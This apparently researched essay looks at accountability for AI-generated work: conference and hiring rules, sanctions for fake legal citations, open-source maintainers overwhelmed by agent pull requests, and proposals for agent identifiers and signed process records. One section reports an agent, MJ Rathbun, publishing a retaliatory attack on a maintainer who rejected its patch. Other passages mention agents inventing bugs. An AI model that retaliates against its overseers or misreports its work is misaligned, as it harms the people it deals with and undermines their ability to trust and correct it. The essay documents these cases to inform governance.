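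A video is harder to fake than the written explanations the agent in the Fedora case gave. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, estimates that generating a convincing video of an author would be too expensive for now, and that reviewers would probably notice someone reading out an AI-written script. The post also raises the concern that the videos will put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage and encourage unconscious bias. A mathematician can understand a proof well and still give a poor talk about it in a second language.

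STOC uses the video only for reviewing and won't publish it, so someone who finds a gap in a proof in 2029 can't watch the author explain that step. They can write to the authors, at least one of whom probably understood the proof in November 2026. The rules don't seem to have deterred many people. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and its public list has 1,665.

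Other conferences limit submissions based on an author's track record. For 2027, ICLR, a machine learning conference, limits each person to 20 papers, or to one if they have never published at a major AI conference. This may reduce submissions from people with little reputation to lose, but an established researcher could still submit 20 papers they don't understand.

Some reviewers are setting their own conditions. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (Hullman and Siddiq, 2026) invites reviewers to turn down papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. Reviewers usually assume that authors chose every claim deliberately and are ready to defend it. Hullman and Siddiq argue that AI-written prose gives them less reason to assume this, and that reviewers, as volunteers, may save their limited time for papers where the authors' involvement is clearer.

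They concede that prose is an imperfect sign of involvement and don't want journals to accept or reject papers on that basis alone. They hope journals will find better ways to check involvement before sending papers out for review. The weakness is serious because a researcher may have done every experiment and used AI only to write clear English, which ICMJE recognises as a helpful use. Another may have written every sentence about an analysis that an agent ran and they never checked. The second paper would pass a test based on prose, although its author would be much less able to explain the results later.

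Universities could apply pressure for longer than a conference can, because researchers' careers depend on them. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who urge hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, in addition to any earlier ones. The group also wants committees to test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand these works, for example by having them explain the ideas at a blackboard. Fortnow mildly endorses this advice. He is more doubtful about relying on disclosure, because people will word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once their jobs depend on them.

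Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that hiring on a few chosen papers is already common in Europe, where many committees and funding bodies ask for about three. This gives researchers a strong reason to know those papers well and much less reason to care about the rest, since "papers 4 up through infinity do not count". A scientist with three excellent papers and thirty that an agent wrote would do fine in an interview about the three, but readers may have questions about any of the thirty-three.

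### What a lawyer's signature means

Resnik and colleagues describe authorship requirements as ethical ideals that nobody can enforce in law, but courts can enforce their rules for signing filings. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every written motion and similar filing. Whoever presents the document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, its factual claims are supported by evidence and its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or a serious case for changing it.

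The words "after a reasonable inquiry" make this certification stricter than the DCO, which protects a contributor who honestly doesn't know. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case can't plead ignorance in the same way, because the lawyer had a duty to check. The certification also covers later advocacy, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a fake case after learning it is fake breaks the rule again.

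Some courts now state the duty more explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Specialist software doesn't remove the need to check. A 2025 study that the library cites found that AI legal research tools which look up real documents before answering gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

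The legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most of them fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database had 712 cases at the end of 2025. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. These figures leave out fake citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about, and they include some decisions where AI use was only alleged. Part of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder, but the threat of punishment hasn't stopped people from filing documents they didn't check.

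Many of those people have no licence to lose. American Legal Blogger reported that 496 of the 1,598 cases known in June 2026 involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others presumably involved people representing themselves, who may not have known how to look up a case.

UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing lawyers had spent dealing with AI fabrications. The court also referred the lawyer to the Alabama State Bar with a recommendation to find them incompetent to practise law, and had its order sent to the chief judges of all three federal districts in Alabama. It could do this because it knew who had signed, and because the other side had a reason to check the citations while the case was still open. A missing expiry date in a date library is harder to spot than a fabricated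 citation, and nobody is paid to look for it.

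## The view that communities should limit work whose makers will not return

Holding submitters responsible only helps a project if they come back when something breaks. Some open-source maintainers no longer expect this of strangers who use agents, and would rather refuse a patch than maintain it for years. They argue that even free, working code can take more work to maintain than it is worth to the project.

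### Why free code is expensive to keep

Nadia Eghbal made the economic case in her 2020 book *Working in Public*, before agents could write whole patches. A review of the book, also called *Working in public*, explains that she starts from the common assumption that software should be free because copying it costs almost nothing, which only holds for code that never changes. Everyone can use a finished release without using it up, but a project that is still developing depends on its maintainers' time. Economists call that time a common-pool resource because many people can draw on it and it can run out, like the fish in a lake.

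*Making is Show Business now* (2020) quotes Eghbal as saying that the problem is "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention", so users who only download the code do no harm. *Notes on Working in Public* describes her idea of an extractive contribution, which is worth less to the project than what a maintainer could have done with the time it took up. Such a contribution may work well. The cache in the date library passed its tests, but if the maintainer gave up a day's work on a serious bug to review it, the library may have been better off without it.

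Review takes time however quickly somebody wrote the code. According to a post from the CNCF, a foundation that hosts cloud software projects, people have to read every pull request, understand it, check that it is correct and secure, consider how hard it will be to maintain, and usually discuss it with the contributor. Often more than one person has to do this. Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules in Kubernetes, once received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes.

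Maintainers who accept a change also take on its upkeep. If the change adds a cache, for example, anyone who later rewrites the time-zone code has to make sure the cache still works with it, and somebody has to answer users' questions about it. A contributor who stays can do some of this work.

### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these costs fit together. A project gains from a pull request if

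p × (V − (1 − s) × u × T) > r

The maintainers spend effort r reviewing a change, whether or not they accept it. They accept it with probability p. An accepted change has value V but needs upkeep of u a year for the T years it is in use. The contributor returns to do a share s of that upkeep, and the maintainers do the rest.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the date library's maintainers measure everything in hours of their own time. A typical change is worth 20 hours to them. It takes two hours to review and three hours a year to maintain for six years, or 18 hours of upkeep.

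| Situation | Pull requests a year | Chance of acceptance | Gain or loss per pull request | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors do half the upkeep | 40 | 1 in 2 | +3.5 hours | +140 hours |
| Contributors never return | 40 | 1 in 2 | −1 hour | −40 hours |
| Contributors never return and submissions multiply | 200 | 1 in 10 | −1.8 hours | −360 hours |

When contributors do half of the 18 hours of upkeep, maintainers do the other nine, and an accepted change is worth 11 hours to them after upkeep. Maintainers accept half of the changes they review, so the average change is worth 5.5 hours, or 3.5 after subtracting the two hours of review. When contributors never return, maintainers do all the upkeep, and an accepted change is worth only two hours. The average is then one hour, which is less than the review takes.

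In the last row, review alone would take 400 hours a year. If the maintainers have 100 hours for it, they can read only a quarter of the pull requests, and the good ones wait in the same queue as the rest.

These results depend heavily on the numbers. If a change were worth 30 hours instead of 20, the library would gain four hours from it at the original acceptance rate even if the contributor disappeared, so the argument is much stronger against minor improvements than against important fixes. If changes are worth 20 hours and half are accepted, the library gains once contributors do only slightly more than two of the 18 hours. The argument doesn't assume that agents write worse code than people, though it would be stronger if their code needed more upkeep.

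### Fewer reasons to be a maintainer

The inequality applies only if there are maintainers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how many developers would still publish open-source packages if agents chose and used the packages on people's behalf.

In the model, a developer pays to build a package, finds out how good it is, and publishes it if the expected reward covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. The reward comes from users who deal with the project directly. They read its documentation, report bugs, and might hire the developer or buy a paid version. Someone whose agent installs the package does none of this. But agents also make packages cheaper to build, which encourages developers.

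With plausible numbers, the lost reward far outweighs the savings from using agents. If 70% of use goes through agents, building software becomes about 12% cheaper, so the reward per user could fall by 11% without reducing the number of developers who take part. But the reward falls by 70%, and in the long run the number of published packages also falls by 70%.

The result depends on developers being rewarded only through direct contact with users, but many maintainers have other income. Koren and colleagues calculate that open source could keep its present size if at least 84% of the reward came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and enterprise licences. They also had no direct estimate of how easily users switch between packages, so they used one from research on video games. Still, they give a real example of the pattern in Tailwind CSS, a toolkit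 for styling websites. Its downloads kept rising while visits to its documentation fell by about 40% from early 2023 and its revenue fell by close to 80%.

The model doesn't include reviewing, so it can't show whether pull requests overwhelm maintainers. It suggests that projects may have fewer maintainers to share the work in future, which would make each hour of their attention more valuable.

### How much submissions have grown

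Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied 294 popular repositories. They used data from 2023 and 2024 to project activity in 2025 without a surge in AI-assisted work. The repositories received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week in total. Overall, the share that maintainers merged was only about 1% lower than projected, but it was 18% lower for people who submitted just one pull request to a repository.

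One-time contributors are the least likely to do any upkeep, so their falling success rate fits the argument for limits. But they sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests each week. The rest came from people who submitted more than once, although submitting again isn't the same as returning to fix old work. The study's data also didn't show who had used AI. The lower success rate could mean worse patches, more suspicious maintainers, or both.

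### Banning AI-assisted work

Yang and colleagues found that a minority of projects with AI rules prohibit AI-assisted work. The programming language Zig has an especially broad ban. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids AI-generated code and text, as well as the use of AI to find bugs, correct spelling, translate or brainstorm. It also forbids people to discuss their use of chatbots in the project's official spaces.

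In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Loris Cro (2026), who works for the foundation behind Zig, explains the ban in terms of lasting relationships with contributors. Cro writes that maintainers could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to help a newcomer finish it. Zig's maintainers help anyway, betting on the person more than on the first patch, because most of a contributor's value comes later, once they know the code and the team trusts them. They also expect contributors to stay responsible for their code for a while after it is merged, since some problems only appear then.

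The worked example leaves out this later value, which can justify losing a few hours on someone's first pull request. Cro thinks this is a bad bet when the newcomer relies on AI. Zig received patches that didn't compile and first pull requests of 10,000 lines. Some people denied using AI, but their answers to reviewers contained chatbot mistakes that made it obvious. Cro accepts that someone could use AI and still be a good contributor, but sees no reason to take the risk when plenty of people don't use it. That reason gets weaker as more developers use agents in their daily work.

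Other bans have less to do with upkeep. *Open Source Projects Are Starting to Reject AI Code* reports that Gentoo, a version of Linux, prohibits anything made with the help of a language model, mainly over security and copyright concerns. A contributor's promise to maintain the code until 2029 would not resolve the copyright problem.

### Limiting or closing submissions

Projects can also reduce what they receive without banning AI, for example by removing an incentive. For six years, the maintainers of curl paid people who reported security flaws. Afroz and colleagues describe how the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30 as people sent in AI-generated ones. The maintainers had to read at least three times as many reports to find each real flaw, and they ended the payments in January 2026. Reports need no upkeep, so the whole burden was reviewing them.

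In June, GitHub (2026) let maintainers limit how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to close one, or get one merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* justifies the limits as Eghbal might, on the grounds that opening a pull request has never been easier but reviewing one takes a person about as long as ever.

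The company behind tldraw, a drawing tool for websites, went further and closed its project to outside code. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, uses AI himself and expects his staff to. But in *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) describes pull requests that looked fine and passed every test, and came from people who had sent dozens more to other projects. Some of them submitted large changes, then abandoned them by never signing the contributor agreement.

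Ruiz's own agent had caused some of the trouble. He used it to turn rough notes into bug reports, and it sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Contributors' agents then wrote fixes for them. In the past, nobody would have put effort into such a poor report. Ruiz could tell which reports made sense, but an outsider's agent assumed they were accurate.

He concludes that once code is easy to write, a project needs outsiders much more for their problems and ideas than for their code. His team can generate the code itself and knows the product better. tldraw's *Contributing* page still asks for feedback and bug reports, and lets people link to example code in their own copy of the project. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports a similar rule at Flue, a toolkit for building agents, which automatically turns outside pull requests into bug reports or discussions. Some of these projects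 prefer to use their own agents, whose habits they know, so if a change fails later, the project itself is the operator of the agent that made it.

### What Apache DataFusion changed

The maintainers of Apache DataFusion, a query engine that developers build into databases, have tried to keep the project open to outsiders while limiting how much outside work they review. One of them, Andrew Lamb, described the changes on 1 December in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). He reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours.

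Lamb used to feel that he owed every contributor a careful review, because someone who had learned the project's code and process had already shown commitment. When a short instruction to an agent can produce a pull request, submitting one is no longer evidence of that commitment, and Lamb found that he had given some changes more attention than their authors had.

DataFusion's maintainers made several changes:

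- They limited outsiders to three open pull requests each, not counting drafts. Contributors have to choose which changes matter most, which helps reviewers decide where to spend their time.
- They asked agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and began closing unsupervised ones sooner.
- They used a script to find accounts that submit a great deal with little apparent effort. They close these accounts' pull requests when the author ignores review comments or pastes in an agent's replies.
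- They moved automatic tests to contributors' own copies of the project, which use the contributors' computing allowance. Tests had sometimes waited more than seven hours to start, and the wait is now back to minutes.

Lamb also asks for changes more often, including on pull requests that another maintainer has approved, because some maintainers seem to approve code just because an agent did. This has improved the code the project merges, including two patches that will be easier to maintain. One shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after he asked its author to read the generated comments and rewrite them in their own words. The other went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, which made the new behaviour much easier to see.

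He also stopped a series of small patches that different people had submitted to the code that handles subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch dealt with one special case and introduced bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers are now designing a general solution. Someone who knew the code's history might have seen the pattern, but each contributor, and probably each agent, saw only one case.

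The measures have made reviewing more manageable, but the number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote, and he doesn't expect that to change.

Per-person limits work best against accounts like the one that opened 12 pull requests, and do less when many people open one each. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 291 unwanted pull requests from 256 people at Click, a Python library for command-line programs, so a limit of three would have stopped few of them.

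### Which pull requests maintainers reject as slop

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled "slop" or a similar term for low-value AI output. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. There were a few a month until mid-2025, but 342 in May 2026 and nearly as many in June and July.

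Maintainers closed 97.9% of the pull requests without merging them, half of them within about six and a half hours. The study only included work that maintainers had already marked as slop, so it doesn't show that AI-assisted work in general is bad. The search also missed projects that use other words or close pull requests without labelling them. About 42% of the cases came from Click and the machine learning library Transformers, so the results partly reflect how two teams work.

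The typical flagged pull request was small, with one commit and two changed files. That matches the median in a study of ordinary pull requests from before AI coding tools. Maintainers therefore can't rely on size to spot unwanted work, although some AI-generated patches are very large.

Raskin and colleagues also recorded the reasons maintainers gave. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 pull requests, mostly at Click and Transformers. They said that 141 broke the project's AI policy, 122 made no sense to them, 117 looked AI-generated, 92 were pointless, and 76 duplicated other open pull requests.

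Maintainers closed most of these pull requests too soon to find out whether the author would come back. This may explain why they mentioned an unresponsive author in only 20 cases, even if their main worry is authors who don't return. They have to guess from the code and the account whether someone will still be around in three years. In 82 cases they cited the author's profile, which might show a new account that had opened many pull requests in a short time. Automatic tools did the same in another 12.

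### The cost to newcomers

A profile is a poor guide to a newcomer. In October, Lamb (2026) said in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that he would give priority to people who use the software, previous contributors, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere. He would also favour changes that another contributor had already approved. He admits that newcomers will find it hard to build a record if nobody reviews their work. But under his old approach, new submissions took so much of his time that longstanding contributors waited weeks for a reply and important projects fell behind.

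The Fedora incident showed that an old account isn't proof of reliability either. GitHub has nevertheless begun to let maintainers exempt people from its limits based on account age or how many of their changes the project has merged, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article. New accounts can still contribute under a limit, but more slowly.

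Closing a project to strangers is harder on them. The maintainers of Joplin, a note-taking app, decided to accept pull requests only from long-term contributors and to close everyone else's without review. In the discussion under Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had contributed for a year asked whether they could continue.

Afroz and colleagues think such rules could eventually harm the projects that adopt them. Maintainers leave, and their replacements usually start as newcomers. A project that turns newcomers away may look healthy for years while its future maintainers go elsewhere. Afroz and colleagues would prefer that projects ask for signs of real engagement, such as an explanation of why a change is needed and which alternatives failed. In their survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 67% said they would be likely to check that contributors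 understand their changes, while 71% said they would be likely to take the easier step of closing suspicious submissions without review.

### Bans are hard to enforce

Only about 14% of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' study disclosed their AI use from the start, so some maintainers judge by appearance, and they can be wrong. Just 4% of contributors protested, for example by questioning the decision or denying that they had used AI. That is mildly reassuring, but a beginner whose patch is rejected within hours may give up without complaining.

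Cro replies that critics who say nobody can detect AI use have misunderstood Zig's ban. Maintainers use it to decide which people to invest in, and they learn about those people over many conversations. This is a reasonable answer for a project that wants lasting relationships, because the ban doesn't need to catch every AI-written line if it discourages people who would have disappeared after one patch. But maintainers still have to spend time on those conversations, and a competent contributor who quietly uses AI could go unnoticed.

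### Useful fixes that projects never receive

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, has had a much better experience. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI-written fixes he saw in other people's copies of the library covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year most have been roughly right. People who once would only have reported a bug now send a patch, and he is grateful for it.

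He sees each pull request as evidence that a user ran into a real problem. At tldraw, Ruiz instead saw contributors' agents fix imaginary bugs. Lamb still sees correct code that solves a problem nobody has. This difference may partly depend on who sends the patches. A user who needs a fix has a reason to test it, while someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may never run the software.

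De Icaza also has AI tools review each patch before he reads it closely, and they find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. In the worked example, if such tools cut the review from two hours to half an hour, a typical change would be worth accepting even from someone who never returned, because the library would gain half an hour instead of losing one. With 200 submissions and one in ten accepted, the library would still lose time, though far less than without the tools.

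A project that refuses AI-assisted work can also lose fixes that somebody has already tested. De Icaza offered a small bug fix to Godot, a game engine, and said that he had used AI. The maintainers rejected it under their guidelines. His team has between 60 and 80 improvements in its own copy of Godot, and finds it easier to keep them there than to argue about policy. He adds that such rules penalise honesty, as a kernel developer said about disclosure. The Godot team might reply that it can't tell his patches from careless ones without reviewing both, and he sympathises with that problem. His own project, SwiftTerm, is much smaller than Godot, and he pays for its review tools himself.

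When a contributor disappears after sending a fix for a critical bug, de Icaza cleans up the code and merges it himself. He considers it his job to decide what goes into the SwiftTerm library, however the code was written. Users can therefore turn to him if the fix fails in 2029, provided he is still willing to do the job.

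## The view that agents and their work should be traceable to a responsible party

SwiftTerm's users know who de Icaza is, but most projects know little about the people whose agents send them patches. Some people would let those agents contribute as long as the project can find out, even years later, who was responsible for each one. Two kinds of record could help. An agent identifier is a checkable label that shows which agent acted and for whom. A process record is a stored, signed account of the sessions that produced a piece of work. A case from February 2026 shows why a project might want both.

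### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request there with a small speed improvement, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it and described this as routine (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had also written up this issue to teach beginners, which had taken him longer than making the change would have. He thought that effort would be wasted on an agent that wouldn't stay. The maintainers later decided against the improvement anyway, because it was fragile and depended too much on the machine.

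The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word attack on him on its own blog. The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page dates the incident to 11 February and lists accusations of bias and "gatekeeping". About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

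The blog post left Shambaugh with the same needs as a project that finds a fault in an old patch. He wanted to know why the agent had written it, and he needed someone to take it down. He had no one to ask, because nobody had claimed the account. The agent's statements didn't help either. In one comment, it said it had deployed itself.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. This time, the site admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect. An AI had produced false or damaging text about him in both cases, but the person responsible could be identified only in the second.

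### What the operator revealed

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This kind of test shows that someone controls an account without revealing their name. The operator published a statement on the agent's blog, which is evidence of control, but Shambaugh still considers their story impossible to verify.

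By that account, the operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran it with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Most of their messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but they kept the agent running for another six days and didn't explain why.

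Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack by itself, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot for it. His best independent evidence is the account's public GitHub activity, which ran continuously for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in. Without the operator's messages or the agent's logs, he couldn't rule out the other explanations.

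Even an honest operator may not be able to explain much about what an agent did. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md, which they can edit. MJ Rathbun's file included an instruction not to back down when it was right, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which might have shown whether a person or the agent wrote the line, but the operator shared only the finished file.

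Shambaugh wants rules for identifying agents and tracing them to their owners, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce those rules. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that the public record would survive. In the Fedora case, investigators lost much of the public record when an account became "ghost".

### What an identifier can name

In an early proposal for identifiers in 2024, Alan Chan and co-authors suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information that other people could look up. They compared this to aircraft, where an ID picks out one plane and can also lead to information about others of the same type. An investigator could use the ID to find out whom to question after an accident, and someone dealing with a malfunctioning agent could find out whom to ask to shut it down. They thought IDs were most worthwhile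 for systems that could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

An identifier doesn't have to refer to an instance. It can also name a model, an agent product or an operator, and these would tell the date library's maintainers different things in 2029:

| What the identifier names | Typical form | What the maintainers could learn | What they still wouldn't know |
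|---|---|---|---|
| A model | A digital fingerprint of the model's weights | Which model wrote the cache | Who used it |
| An agent product or set-up | A published description of the agent and its tools | What the agent was able to do | Who used it, if many people use the same product |
| One running instance | A short-lived certificate for the running program | Which run produced the patch | Whose run it was, unless somebody kept a record |
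| An operator | A signed permission to act for a person or company | Whom to contact | Why the cache has no expiry date |

Some of these forms prove less than they seem to. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, a developer's written description of a model, doesn't prove that the model somebody is running matches it. A certificate for a running instance proves that a trusted program is at the other end of the connection, but it doesn't show what the program will do next.

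The operator is the most useful party to name for long-term accountability, because only a person or organisation can still have duties after the session ends. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as delegated identity. The agent carries a permission traceable to someone with legal standing, and that permission should narrow each time the agent passes on part of its task. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, handles a single handover well. No deployed standard lets anyone verify a longer chain, so an operator could become hard to trace after two or three handovers.

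Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which only 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared keys, which are passwords for software, and the rest let agents use credentials meant for a human employee. If ten agents share one key, the organisation's records may not show which of them wrote a patch.

Some products do identify themselves to outsiders. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to a website, so the site can check that the request came from that product. If ChatGPT agent had opened the date library's pull request, the maintainers could have confirmed which product opened it. They would still have had to ask OpenAI who was using the agent, and OpenAI would need to have kept that information until 2029 and be willing to share it.

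### Work on shared standards

In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, contributed to the consensus that followed. Traceable identity is one of its ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, agents should have unique identifiers that others can verify. Their credentials should cover only certain actions, expire after a limited time, and be non-transferable. These measures should let other parties check who they are dealing with, attribute actions afterwards, and step in when an agent malfunctions.

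The voluntary guidance also divides up the work. Model developers would supply verifiable information about their models and report major changes. Agent developers would build the systems that issue credentials, and operators would manage those credentials over time. Cloud companies would tie each credential to the place where the agent runs, so that a thief couldn't use it elsewhere.

Time limits are sensible for security, since a thief can do little with a credential that expires in an hour. They create a problem for the date library, where someone needs to interpret the credential three years later. The credential can expire without harming accountability as long as its issuer keeps a record of whom it was for. Many agents exist only for a short task, so an issuer might have to keep thousands of these records for a single operator.

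The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is studying how to apply identity and authorisation standards to agents. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the NCCoE had published a concept paper with five focus areas but no guidance on implementation. Another part of NIST had started a broader initiative on agent standards in February.

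Otsuka and colleagues found the same unevenness across the other standards they reviewed, and found no standard that covers an agent's identity from start to finish. The most mature standards authenticate a running program. Those for passing on permissions work only in simple cases, and governance documents mostly describe problems. The maintainers would need the less mature parts to find an operator.

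### Why agents are hard to identify

A passport works because its holder has one body, which changes slowly and can be compared with a photograph. Agents have nothing similar. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them and run many identical instances, and Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying each instance to particular hardware. An agent without memory of its earlier sessions also can't confirm what it did in them.

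An investigator also cannot reliably recognise an agent by its behaviour, which varies from run to run and can change completely with new instructions. The agent MJ Rathbun kept its name while its operator switched models and its personality file changed, so a maintainer who had checked it carefully one week might have been dealing with a very different agent the next.

Agents can also create sub-agents to do part of a task. A sub-agent might write the cache, hand it to the main agent and end a minute later. The main agent's identifier would then lead to the right operator, but the sub-agent's would do so only if somebody had recorded the link between the two agents.

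These problems are much worse for identifying an agent than for identifying its operator. MJ Rathbun's operator was presumably the same person whichever model they were using. If an identifier reliably led to that person, it wouldn't matter much that nobody could say exactly what the agent was.

### Registering agents

One way to make that link reliable is to require operators to register their agents. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, its stated abilities and how it is deployed. But the developer may not be the operator, since thousands of people could run an agent from the same developer.

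Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more ambitious scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each agent would have an entry in an independent registry, tied to at least one legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that the law recognises. They expect each country to run its own registry eventually. The entry would also contain a cryptographic commitment to the agent's identity and state, so that software could check whether an acting agent is the registered one.

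The operator would write terms for what the agent may do. Before each important action, software would check the action against these terms and allow it, refuse it, refer it to a human or forward it for a decision elsewhere. For example, the operator of MJ Rathbun could have forbidden it to publish posts about named people. But the operator would have had to think of that rule and want it, and this operator mostly told the agent to respond as it liked.

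AULA would require each sub-agent to have its own registry entry, listed under the agent that created it, before it acted. The sub-agent could never have more authority than that agent. The entries would still lead back to the same legal person after the sub-agent had ended. If a sub-agent had written the cache, the date library's investigator could follow the sub-agent's entry up to the company that ran the main agent.

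Blycha and colleagues describe their method for sub-agents and copies as conceptual, and leave testing whether it works and what it costs to future simulations. They have an interest in its adoption, since they invite governments and companies to contact them for confidential commercial discussions. The scheme also requires much new infrastructure, including registries, operators' terms in a form that software can apply, and checks at both ends of a transaction.

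Registration can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computer without telling anybody. Blycha and colleagues accept this, but argue that registered parties would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would then find it hard to buy services or do business. In MJ Rathbun's case, GitHub would have been the obvious party to refuse, but the agent worked through an ordinary account, using a tool that human developers also use. GitHub would have had to detect that it was an agent or ask every contributor for proof of identity.

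Blycha and colleagues also discuss orphan agents, whose operators have died, dissolved, hidden their identity, or never existed as legal persons. They argue that if only registered agents can do business, the question of who answers for an orphan doesn't arise. That may be true when the agent acts, but the question can arise later. Suppose a company registers its agent correctly in 2026, contributes the cache and closes in 2028. In 2029 the maintainers can use the registry to find out who was responsible, but they have no one to contact. Even when the operator still exists, registration doesn't settle who pays, which is a matter for liability law.

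### One commit with a process record

Identifying MJ Rathbun's operator did not explain the attack, because the operator hadn't followed what the agent was doing. A process record is meant to preserve the explanation without relying on anyone's memory. Kainan and Hershman published a design for one, called Agentic Process Evidence, in October 2026. The clearest example of what it can cover is a commit, but it can also cover support cases and code reviews.

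Suppose that Daniel Okafor's employer, Ferryline, had used this design when he contributed the cache to the date library. Okafor asks the agent to make date conversion faster. While the agent works, recording software attached to its program saves a timestamped event for each step. The software records Okafor's instructions, the agent's written reasoning, every file the agent reads or changes, and the agent's reply. Okafor then starts a second session to write the tests, which gets its own log. Both logs go into storage that the agent can't reach, because an agent that could edit its own log could delete the record of a mistake.

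The logs can't name the finished work yet, because the commit has no number until Okafor saves it. Once it does, the recording software calculates a digest of each log. A digest is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the log would produce a different digest, and finding another file with the same digest is practically impossible. The software then writes a statement that links the commit to both logs. A simplified version might look like this, with invented values:

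```
outcome:       commit 7c1e94b2
process type:  code development
agent:         Claude Code, using claude-opus-4-6
session logs:  logs.ferryline.example/session-1   sha256 5e0b...
               logs.ferryline.example/session-2   sha256 c94f...
owner:         daniel@ferryline.example
reviewers:     daniel@ferryline.example
result:        COMPLETED
started:       2026-12-02 09:14
ended:         2026-12-02 09:52
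```

Finally, the software signs the statement with a key that the agent can't use, and stores the signed statement with the logs. Before the code moves on, such as to a merge or release, an automatic check can look up the statement and confirm that an authorised signer produced it, that it refers to the right commit and that the logs still match their digests. If the statement is missing or any of these tests fails, the check blocks the code from moving on.

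In 2029 an investigator with access to these records could start from the commit, find the logs and search them for the word "expiry". She might find that the agent had left out the expiry date on purpose. If the subject didn't come up in either session, the omission was probably an oversight. The kernel's old "Assisted-by" tags could have identified only the agent and model. She should still treat the agent's reasoning with some caution, since a model's account of its reasons doesn't always match what led to its output.

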